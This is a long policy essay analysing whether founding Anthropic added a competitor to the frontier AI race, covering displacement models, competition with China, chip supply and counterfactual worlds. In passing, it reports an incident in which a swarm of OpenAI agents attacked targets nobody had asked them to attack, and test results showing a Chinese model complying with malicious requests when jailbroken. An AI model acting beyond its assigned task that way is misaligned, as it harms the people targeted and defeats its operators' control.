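Other users disputed the commenter's first step. One denied that removing one company is easier than removing two half its size, arguing that outsiders would find it easier to shut down a hundred companies with one employee each than one company with a hundred employees. Another compared the labs to snowballs rolling downhill and said that if one is stopped, the other may grow faster until nobody can stop it. Karnofsky expects much the same of Anthropic's rivals. A third user thought that xAI and China were driving the race, so a deal among the leading three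 would not end it.

The commenter's argument explains why an extra lab makes an agreement harder to reach, but it also depends on the additive model and offers no evidence that Anthropic was an extra lab. If another lab would have taken Anthropic's place, an agreement in a world without Anthropic would need just as many signatures, and one of them might have to come from a less willing lab.

Company leaders and staff say that the lack of an agreement is keeping them from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's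 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same view among the people building the technology, that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no lab can risk starting one alone. Karnofsky rejected a similar picture in 2025, saying that too many developers had no wish to slow down. The number of developers matters more as more of them come to want a slowdown, because if most would refuse to sign an agreement, it makes little difference how many there are.

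Dario Amodei has suggested that a small group could reach a deal. At Davos in January 2026, he said that if American companies stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining contest would be "competition between me and Demis", referring to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. SmarterX reported that he was "very confident that we can work out" that contest. He did not mention OpenAI, whose chief executive he had parted from on bad terms. Two leaders who trust each other may be more likely to reach a deal than two who don't, so the number of labs is only a rough guide to the chance of one.

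A careful newcomer could even improve that chance. In the calculation above, adding a fourth lab that is certain to accept a pause leaves the chance that all agree at 34 percent. If the new lab's advocacy also raises each rival's probability of accepting from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance rises to 51 percent. Anthropic has some claim to this role. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, but warns that American antitrust law might forbid such a deal. That obstacle exists for two labs as much as for four, and only a change in the law or a government order would remove it.

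### Each founder distrusted the labs that came before

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who thought existing labs were in the wrong hands. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought. The Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they distrusted Altman. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's conduct as immoral and as a possible danger to humanity, and that the new company emphasized the contrast. Ilya Sutskever, another senior OpenAI researcher, later left to found Safe Superintelligence.

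Amodei acknowledged the resemblance at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that OpenAI was founded with claims that it "would do exactly this", meaning build the technology in the right way.

Researchers leaving a lab to found a safer one is a familiar enough pattern to have become a joke. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic*, a satirical piece by Deogin dated 1 April 2025, urged worried staff to quit the company and set up a safer lab, which it claimed had "literally never happened before". The new lab would have OpenAI's old structure, with a non-profit board that could dismiss the chief executive, a profit-making arm to pay for computing, and a partnership with a large technology company.

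The joke rests on a serious objection to the fixed-slot model. None of these founders replaced the lab they distrusted. DeepMind remained at the frontier after OpenAI arrived, and OpenAI remained after Anthropic arrived. Under that model, each new lab replaced some other newcomer that never appeared, and the founders had no particular quarrel with that newcomer. Their evidence that an existing lab is careless therefore does not show that the newcomer would have been careless, or that there would have been one.

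If every founder assumes that the number of frontier labs is fixed, none feels responsible when it grows. Suppose three groups each start a lab, believing that *d* is 1 when it is actually 0.6. Each adds a net 0.4 of a competitor, and together they add 1.2, but each can sincerely attribute the increase to someone else. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the Lightcone offices, a workspace for people concerned about AI risk, gave a similar concern as a reason for closing them. He thought that people in his own community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, supporting the company amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race".

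A defender of fixed slots can answer that the number of slots was going to grow anyway. Investors came to expect enormous profits from AI between 2015 and 2026, so the free-entry model predicts more places at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic may each have taken a place that opened as the market expanded, and their founders' stories are not false just because they are similar.

This answer works only if the market grew for reasons unconnected with the labs. Hao's account suggests that much of the growth came from ChatGPT, which built on GPT-3, a model that several of Anthropic's founders had helped develop. If a safety-minded group helped create the demand that drew in competitors, it is partly responsible for those competitors. The objection then applies more strongly to the founders' years at OpenAI than to Anthropic, which had not released a model when ChatGPT came out.

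The number of labs can rise under both models, so separating them requires other evidence, starting with when new labs appear. If expected profit creates openings for labs, new ones should cluster after good commercial news, and many of their founders should have no interest in safety. If conviction creates the openings, labs should appear after quarrels inside existing ones, whether or not there is money to be made. Anthropic looks more like a case of conviction, because an investor worried about AI risk led its first funding round, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Its later rounds drew on ordinary investors, so they are much weaker evidence either way.

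Records of failed attempts would be more direct evidence. If lab E was a real possibility in 2021 or 2022, some team probably tried to raise money for a frontier lab and lost its investors, chips or recruits to Anthropic. A few well-documented cases would strongly support the fixed-slot model. If nobody can name one, that would support the additive model, but less than it might seem, because some teams would have given up before asking anyone for money.

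Departures from the frontier provide another test. When a developer falls behind or gives up, the fixed-slot model predicts that a newcomer will replace it within a few years, provided the market has not shrunk, while the additive model predicts that the frontier will have one fewer competitor. If an existing rival grew larger instead, that would fit the additive model better, since the number of competitors would still have fallen.

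## The case that the place would go to China

Some defenders of frontier labs argue that if safety-minded people in democracies do not build frontier AI, Chinese developers will lead. In this version of the replacement argument, the place at stake is the national lead in AI. China is already a rival for it, so nobody has to guess who the substitute would be.

Officials and company leaders have made arguments of this kind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI,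 WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes all three statements.

Dario Amodei's statements come closer to the replacement argument. In January 2026, Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

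*2028* (Anthropic, May 2026) makes the fullest version of this case. It argues that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for everyone. Repression has always required large numbers of human enforcers, and powerful AI could do their work. Anthropic also considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs pursuing frontier AI. The company's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

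If the substitute would be a Chinese lab, there is also evidence about whether it would be less careful, whereas one could only guess about an imaginary start-up. According to Anthropic, only three of thirteen top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, but the second finding does not rely on Anthropic's claims.

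### The West stopping and one lab stopping

People often conflate two claims in the national argument: that the West as a whole must not stop developing frontier AI, and that one more Western lab changes China's position.

Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, agreed with Amodei in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted more than he had shown about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asked, for example, how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Neither point settles whether the West needs a fourth or fifth frontier lab.

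China leads only if its best model is more capable than every Western lab's best model. Removing one Western lab therefore changes which side leads only if that lab was the only one ahead of China. If another Western lab is also ahead, the removal can shorten the Western lead but not end it. For example, if the top Western lab is eight months ahead of China and the runner-up is six months ahead, losing the top lab shortens the Western lead from eight months to six.

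Soon after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. By that count, if one of the American companies had not existed, two to four would have remained.

Unlike lab E, Chinese developers are in the race whether or not Anthropic is, so their existence does not raise the displacement fraction, *d*. They could raise it only by growing stronger in Anthropic's absence. For that to happen, something Anthropic now has would have to reach them and ease whatever is holding them back.

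### What holds Chinese developers back

China's main shortage is computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported an Epoch AI analysis based on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American advantage in computing power at roughly seven to one, but the lead in models at only six to nine months.

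The gap in production is much wider. Feith cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is at least 43 times Huawei's. Anthropic cites a separate analysis in which Huawei's output is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China has more computing power than its own factories could supply, so its position depends a good deal on whether it can get foreign chips.

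The United States restricts that supply through export controls on the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judged that the controls had substantially slowed China, though chips well suited to running models kept flowing there for months after officials received warnings. RAND also explained that China could still produce competitive models because a developer can gather its chips for a single training run, so the controls do more to hold back the whole industry than to stop any one run.

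Chinese labs have also found ways around US export rules. Anthropic mentions a federal case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also mentions press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its essay in May.

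Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors, but executives in China also say that a shortage of chips constrains them. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". A common objection is that Chinese engineers learn to do more with less when chips are scarce. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which require a lot of computing power.

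Chinese labs are short of money too. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. As part of a joint investigation, the chairs of two House committees wrote that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going.

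The free-entry model therefore fits Chinese developers badly, because a developer that can survive years of losses with state support does not need a Western lab to leave a profitable place. Its size depends more on what the Chinese government will fund and how many chips it can get. More revenue would help, but the developer still couldn't buy chips that suppliers are barred from selling to it.

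Export policy can therefore change China's position far more than the loss of one lab could. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that the American advantage in computing power, then about ten to one, could end up between 1.7 to one and 30 to one, depending on export controls. Anthropic campaigns for strict controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington in September 2026 not to sell China either of them. If this lobbying has worked, it may be the company's largest effect on China. But a policy institute could lobby for the same controls without training a model, although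 officials might listen to it less.

### What would pass to a Chinese lab

Suppose Anthropic vanished from the industry, leaving behind its chips, customers, staff and published methods.

Without Anthropic, other Western developers would take most of the chips it uses, since they want more computing power than they can get and the law restricts chip sales to China. Chinese labs could still use some of the chips by renting data centres abroad, which is a reason to close that loophole whether or not Anthropic exists.

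An additional Western lab might even weaken the West's strongest project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued that the computing power in a single project is what counts, and that America's total is split among many companies. Suppose American labs have 70 units between them and China has 10. Five equal American labs would have 14 units each, but seven would have only 10 each, and a Chinese national project that pooled all of China's units could match any of the seven. This weakening lasts only while the labs share a fixed supply of computing power, as is also true when a lab splits in two.

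Customers can switch to Chinese models more easily. The main cases in the House investigation, which began in April 2026, were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. All three American companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairs said the companies did so because these models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and because no American developer offers the same combination.

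IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

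Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Customers can therefore switch to Chinese models without sending revenue to China, so spending figures will understate how widely American companies use these models. Chinese developers can still benefit from this use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which brings more adoption. By March 2026 programmers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Chinese developers may also start to receive payment, since the House chairs found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

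Anthropic's customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese models. They pay for a closed model, and OpenAI and Google sell the nearest substitutes. Some customers might switch to Qwen if Anthropic's absence let those two companies raise their prices, though large companies with demanding work would probably be the last to do so. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, so those customers have already had to look elsewhere.

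The chairs identified a gap in American open-weight models, and another closed lab does little to fill it. A new Western lab that openly released a capable model that was cheap to run might win back far more of these users than a closed lab would, but it would also give that model to every Chinese developer.

Few of Anthropic's staff seem likely to end up in China. Wang writes that American labs attract researchers from all over the world, including many from China, with higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. Other American labs could offer the same to someone leaving Anthropic. A few Chinese researchers might go home, but Chinese labs already have excellent people and lack chips.

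Published methods differ from the other three because many labs can use the same method at once. If Anthropic had never existed, Chinese developers would have fewer papers to read and no vacant place to take. They would also lack its published safety research, and might be less careful as a result. Anthropic generally withholds work that makes models more capable, so its papers are probably only a minor help to anyone trying to catch up.

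### Insurance against one lab's failure

The best defense of an additional lab is that nobody knows in advance which Western lab will succeed. A lab may bet on a method that fails, lose its best researchers or cause an accident that leads the government to shut it down. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. If the West depended on a single developer, it could lose its lead after a worse accident of that kind.

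Suppose each Western lab has a one-in-five chance of falling behind the best Chinese lab, independently of the others. With one Western lab, the chance that China takes the lead is 20 percent. Adding a second lowers it by 16 points, to 4 percent, and adding a third lowers it by only 3.2 more, to 0.8 percent.

Assuming that the labs would fail independently is generous, because some events would hit every Western lab at once. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could go to war. Washington could also loosen its export controls. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shared disaster that gives China the lead, the total risk of China taking the lead is 8.8 percent with two labs, 5.8 percent with three and 5.2 percent with four. The fourth lab therefore lowers the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

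Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a particular lab can matter more than this. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026. By September, according to the House chairs, an American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Without Anthropic, Zhipu might have reached that level first, but only if no other Western lab had reached it in those five months and Zhipu had not needed Anthropic's work to reach it so soon.

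Extra Western labs also make caution less risky. If three Western labs are ahead of China, any one of them can hold back a worrying model for some months without giving China the lead. A safety-motivated lab that values this backup should find it easier to slow down, and it cannot easily also argue that China leaves it no choice but to keep up.

### What a Western lab gives its followers

A Western lab can also help the Chinese developers it is trying to stay ahead of. The main route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that this gives them nearly the same capability at a fraction of the cost. It says they also use American models as tools in their own research. The House chairs concluded that much of China's apparent progress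 depends on capabilities extracted through distillation.

That conclusion implies that every advance at an American lab also helps its rivals. Suppose a new lab moves the Western frontier forward by six months, and Chinese developers move forward by four months by copying it. The Western lead grows by two months, but Chinese systems become dangerous four months sooner. Someone who mainly fears Chinese domination may accept that tradeoff, but it is a loss for someone who fears losing control of AI wherever it is built, because the Western systems also arrive six months sooner.

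The counterargument has to pass the same test as the national argument. If Claude did not exist, Chinese developers would distil models from OpenAI and Google instead, and would lose only the capabilities they could get from Claude alone. That loss would be small if Anthropic were one of several similar labs, and large if it were well ahead, which is also when its absence would hurt the West most. Anthropic wants the government to punish distillation and help labs detect it, which would let the West keep more of the benefit of any new advance.

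Competition may also affect how hard China tries. Chan (2026), testifying to a House committee in April, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could provoke a Chinese one. Strange Loop Canon argues that this picture is too convenient. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved money quickly towards new strategic aims. If Beijing's aims can change that fast, American labs that justify themselves by the need to beat China may help change them.

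## What exactly would be filled?

In the national version of the replacement argument, the place to be filled is clearly the lead over China. People who argue about a single American lab seldom say what place they mean. After Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic, members of an online forum discussed where the money would otherwise have gone. One thought that without Anthropic, probably no company indifferent to safety could have competed with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nobody else to back. Another mentioned xAI and Inflection AI. A participant who thought those two would have been founded anyway then added that they had been imagining Anthropic turning Amazon down, not Anthropic never existing.

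The forum members were mixing up two things: what the place is, and which world to compare with ours.

### Five kinds of place

A frontier lab receives investment, uses a share of the world's chips, employs a team of researchers, holds a rank in the market and takes part in policy talks. The claim that someone else would fill a lab's place could refer to any of these.

One forum commenter calls Anthropic a "middleman" between investors who want AI research and researchers who want to be paid for it, and argues that without Anthropic the same money would have reached researchers through OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta. The commenter assumes the total is fixed, but it isn't. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, for $56 billion to $63 billion. If the underwriters had also bought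 the 124 million extra shares available to them, the sale would have raised about $72 billion at the top price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Investors were willing to pay more than the company had estimated, though the figures don't show whether they took the money out of other AI companies.

Investors can switch to another company quickly, but that may not help that company. A fund that buys existing Alphabet shares pays the shareholders who sell them, so Alphabet gets no extra money to spend on chips unless it also issues new shares.

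The supply of chips comes closest to a fixed total, at least over a few months, because factories cannot quickly make more than they planned. Over several years, large orders lead manufacturers to expand. Existing developers can quickly divide up the chips without anyone founding a lab E. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic, within the month, all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's own lab, xAI, had already moved its training to a newer site, according to remarks by Elon Musk quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Chips could presumably move the other way as fast. Some of the companies most likely to take them already own them. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers and could "prioritize their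 own compute needs", according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

A team is different, because it is made of particular people. Anthropic's founders could work in only one place, so it makes more sense to ask where else they would have gone than who would have replaced them. The number of people who can train a frontier model is nearly fixed in any one year, but it grows as labs teach others how. A rival might hire one such person within weeks, but assembling a group that works well together takes longer. In 2026 a forum user argued that xAI was no longer a frontier lab, because all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left along with much of the technical talent. The user thought the race might speed up if a more competent developer took over xAI's computing power. Someone else estimated that xAI was only three months behind the leaders. If xAI had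 dropped out of the frontier, its case shows that a company can keep its chips and still fall behind because it lost its team.

A place in the ranking is the easiest kind to fill. As long as there are at least three labs, one of them is third, and if it disappears, the next one immediately becomes third.

### A seat at the White House

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for each company to have four layers of checks, some carried out by outsiders and by independent boards.

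The host of such talks decides how many companies take part. The list included Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, so the White House did not choose companies simply by how their AI models ranked. Without Anthropic, it could have invited another company or accepted five signatures, and it could have made either decision in a day.

A substitute would probably have used the seat differently. Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. It is harder to tell whether Amodei's presence changed the terms, which are light. Still, the holder's views matter most in a seat like this, and here a defender of Anthropic can make a good case without claiming that the number of places is fixed.

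That case has a drawback, because companies seem to earn these seats partly by succeeding in the market. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum writer CA23 (2026), who is mostly critical of Anthropic, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A lab that wants the seat for those reasons may have to build frontier models to keep it.

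### Some lab is always third

People who say somebody would have taken Anthropic's place are often right about rank, but they then draw a conclusion about something other than rank. Their reasoning goes like this.

1. Some lab is always third.
2. If the lab now in third place did not exist, another lab would be third.
3. Therefore another lab would have had the same abilities at about the same time.

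The first two statements are true of any ranking with enough labs, but the conclusion that the replacement argument needs doesn't follow from them. A lab contributes to the danger through what its models can do and how early they can do it, and we can't infer either from its rank.

Suppose lab A leads, with B two months behind it, C three months behind and F nine months behind. If C had never existed, F would be third. But F's best model would still be nine months behind A's, and it would take another six months for a third lab to match what C can do now. If we count only labs within six months of the leader as frontier developers, there would be two instead of three.

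The wait might be shorter than six months, because F might have gained some of C's customers, chips and staff and moved faster. But A and B might have gained them instead, leaving F's pace unchanged. The ranking doesn't show which would have happened, so anyone who says that F would have caught up needs evidence about where those resources would have gone.

The same confusion arises over first place. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) criticised "plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, spend their lead making it safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. A lab can be first by a week or by a year, but a week leaves almost no time for the safety work. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Someone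 will always be first, so a defender of plan C has to show that the careful lab's lead would be long enough for that work.

### One more company is not one more unit of racing

Critics of new labs can make the matching mistake by counting companies and concluding that a fourth one adds a full competitor to the race.

Suppose three frontier developers, A, B and C, each have 30 units of computing power, and F, far behind them, has 6. A new lab, D, reaches the frontier with 18 units. Of these, 12 would otherwise have gone to A, B and C, which now have 26 each. The other 6 exist only because D ordered them. The number of frontier developers has risen by a third, from three to four, while total computing power has risen by about 6 percent, from 96 units to 102.

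The displacement fraction, *d*, now depends on what we measure:

- By rank, *d* is 1, because F would have been fourth without D.
- By computing power, *d* is about 0.67, because A, B and C would have had two thirds of D's chips.
- By the number of frontier developers, *d* is 0, because F is too far behind to count as one.

A defender and a critic of D could agree on every fact in this example and still report opposite values of *d*.

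Total computing power can also understate a newcomer's effect on the race. If A, B and C shorten their safety testing because D has appeared, the race may speed up by far more than 6 percent. Counting companies can therefore overstate or understate a newcomer's effect, and it can miss other large changes altogether. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the number of competitors stayed the same, but over 220,000 chips went to a lab that badly needed them. According to Axios, Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth and was growing eightyfold.

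### Four worlds without Anthropic

Even people who agree on what the place is can be comparing our world with different alternatives.

In one scenario, the founders leave OpenAI and go their separate ways, to universities, other companies or government, and nobody starts Anthropic. This frees up very little money for others in 2021, since Anthropic's first funding round was only $124 million. The billions it raised later matter more, and some of the chips it eventually ordered might never have been made.

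In another scenario, Anthropic's founders stay at OpenAI. There is one fewer company, but the leading one keeps several of the people who knew most about scaling models. Their staying might only have delayed Anthropic. People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders enough to leave in 2020 might have left in 2022 instead and started a similar and equally careful company.

The founders could also have started a research organisation that studied small models, or large ones built by others, without training frontier models itself. In 2023 Anthropic argued against this course, saying that some safety research needs frontier systems. If that is right, some of that research would have been lost. The founders would also have avoided strengthening OpenAI, and would have left Anthropic's rank and nearly all of its chips to other developers.

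Something similar is still open to Anthropic. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the safety researcher Irving (2026), describes a lab that stops its frontier training runs and moves the staff concerned to alignment and product work. If other labs don't pause in response, it starts training again. Irving complains that Scott Alexander had argued against a weaker plan, in which the lab lets those people go. Irving's version keeps them away from rivals but leaves the lab with many spare chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on running models for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A pause could therefore affect up to four fifths of that spending. Rivals could train on the spare chips if the lab rented them out,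 but would gain little if it used them for safety research or for customers.

In the last alternative, Anthropic exists until now and then closes. This is the extreme case of a proposal called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Vitalik explains it, people who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and take their concerns to the media and governments. If everyone at Anthropic did so, the company would close. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defends the proposal and argues that people who leave major labs and raise the alarm have an effect. That effect is missing from the other alternatives. Anthropic closing in protest would be worldwide news, but nobody would have noticed in 2021 if seven people had decided not to start a company.

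### Closing is not founding in reverse

If Anthropic closes in 2026, its rivals will have a trained workforce and working data centres to pick up, which they would not have had if nobody had founded it. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Some were experts when they arrived, but others learned at Anthropic how to build and run frontier models, and they would bring that knowledge to any rival that hired them.

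Anthropic's chips are also largely in its competitors' buildings. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. Google might therefore have to choose between keeping the chips for its own models and holding Anthropic to the contract, and in a severe shortage of computing power it might well keep the chips. SpaceX could take back Colossus 1 because either side can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus.

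Customers could leave even faster. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Suppose the rivals have 100 units of staff and chips between them, and the lab has 30. If nobody had founded the lab, 10 of its 30 units would have gone to the rivals. The other 20 exist only because the lab trained the people and ordered the chips.

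| | Rivals hold | The lab holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founded the lab | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| The lab exists | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| The lab closes and rivals take everything | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| The lab closes and rivals take half | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Closing the lab would leave one fewer company, which might ease the pressure on the rest and make an agreement among them easier. But it would not undo all the effects of founding the lab, because even if half of its people and chips left the field, rivals would end up with more of both than if the lab had never existed.

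One can therefore think, without contradiction, that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. Even if Anthropic added a competitor in 2021, closing it would not necessarily take a whole competitor's resources out of the race. Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would snap up Anthropic's capital and talent applies only to closing it.

The founders also no longer control the decision alone. In 2021 they could have chosen not to start. Since the share sale they have held 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, but a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. The directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the company's public purpose, so they might sell the trained models to a rival rather than switch them off.

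Running out of money might not close the lab either. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the American government should take over both companies if investors abandon them. Most of the team, chips and models might then stay together under government ownership.

The table below gives a rough judgement of who would fill each kind of place in each of the four worlds, and how soon. Better evidence about chips, money and staff could change several entries.

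| Kind of place | Nobody founds Anthropic | Founders stay at OpenAI | Research without frontier models | Anthropic closes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient for investment | Perhaps nobody in 2021; other labs get part of the later money | OpenAI gets part of it, probably from its next funding round | The lab raises much less; other labs get part of the rest over several years | Investors can switch to rivals within days, but new funding rounds take months |
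| Share of the chip supply | Rivals use some of the chips as they are made; others are never made | The same, with more going to OpenAI | The same, apart from the few chips the lab needs | Rivals and cloud suppliers take over working chips within weeks or months |
| Team of researchers | Never forms; its members scatter | Remains at OpenAI with no gap | Stays together, outside the race | Rivals hire many of about 5,300 people over weeks or months |
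| Rank in the market | The next lab holds it, probably with a weaker model | The same, with OpenAI perhaps further ahead | The next lab holds it, perhaps with help from published research | The next lab moves up at once, and rivals gain customers |
| Seat in policy talks | The host invites another company or nobody | OpenAI's leaders speak for the company, whatever the founders think | The lab may advise, but is less likely to sign as a developer | The seat may stay empty; former staff may still influence the talks |

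## Whether a new lab's chips come from its rivals

Computing power is the part of a lab's place in the race that analysts can measure best. If a new lab's chips would otherwise have gone to rival frontier developers, the rivals lose about as much computing power as the lab gains, and the race's total does not grow. If the chips would have gone to an advertising system or a biology company, or would not have been made, the total grows. Compute displacement is the computing power that rival frontier developers lose for each unit the new lab obtains. The fixed-slot model holds for chips only if compute displacement is close to 1.

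### How chips reach a lab

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that American labs use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A factory joins the processor and its memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers build these units into machines, and cloud companies install the machines in data centres with enough electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip starts work between six weeks and six months after the chip company records the sale.

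Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

Large labs usually rent for years at a time. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent, reports that AI labs dominate contracts of four to five years. One such contract can reserve 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These deals are hard to leave. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can end its main agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the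 breach.

Long contracts also protect a lab from newcomers. If OpenAI has reserved a data centre for five years, a new lab cannot simply outbid it for those chips. But OpenAI may lose the next batch it wanted, or pay more for it, so a new lab mostly slows its rivals' growth.

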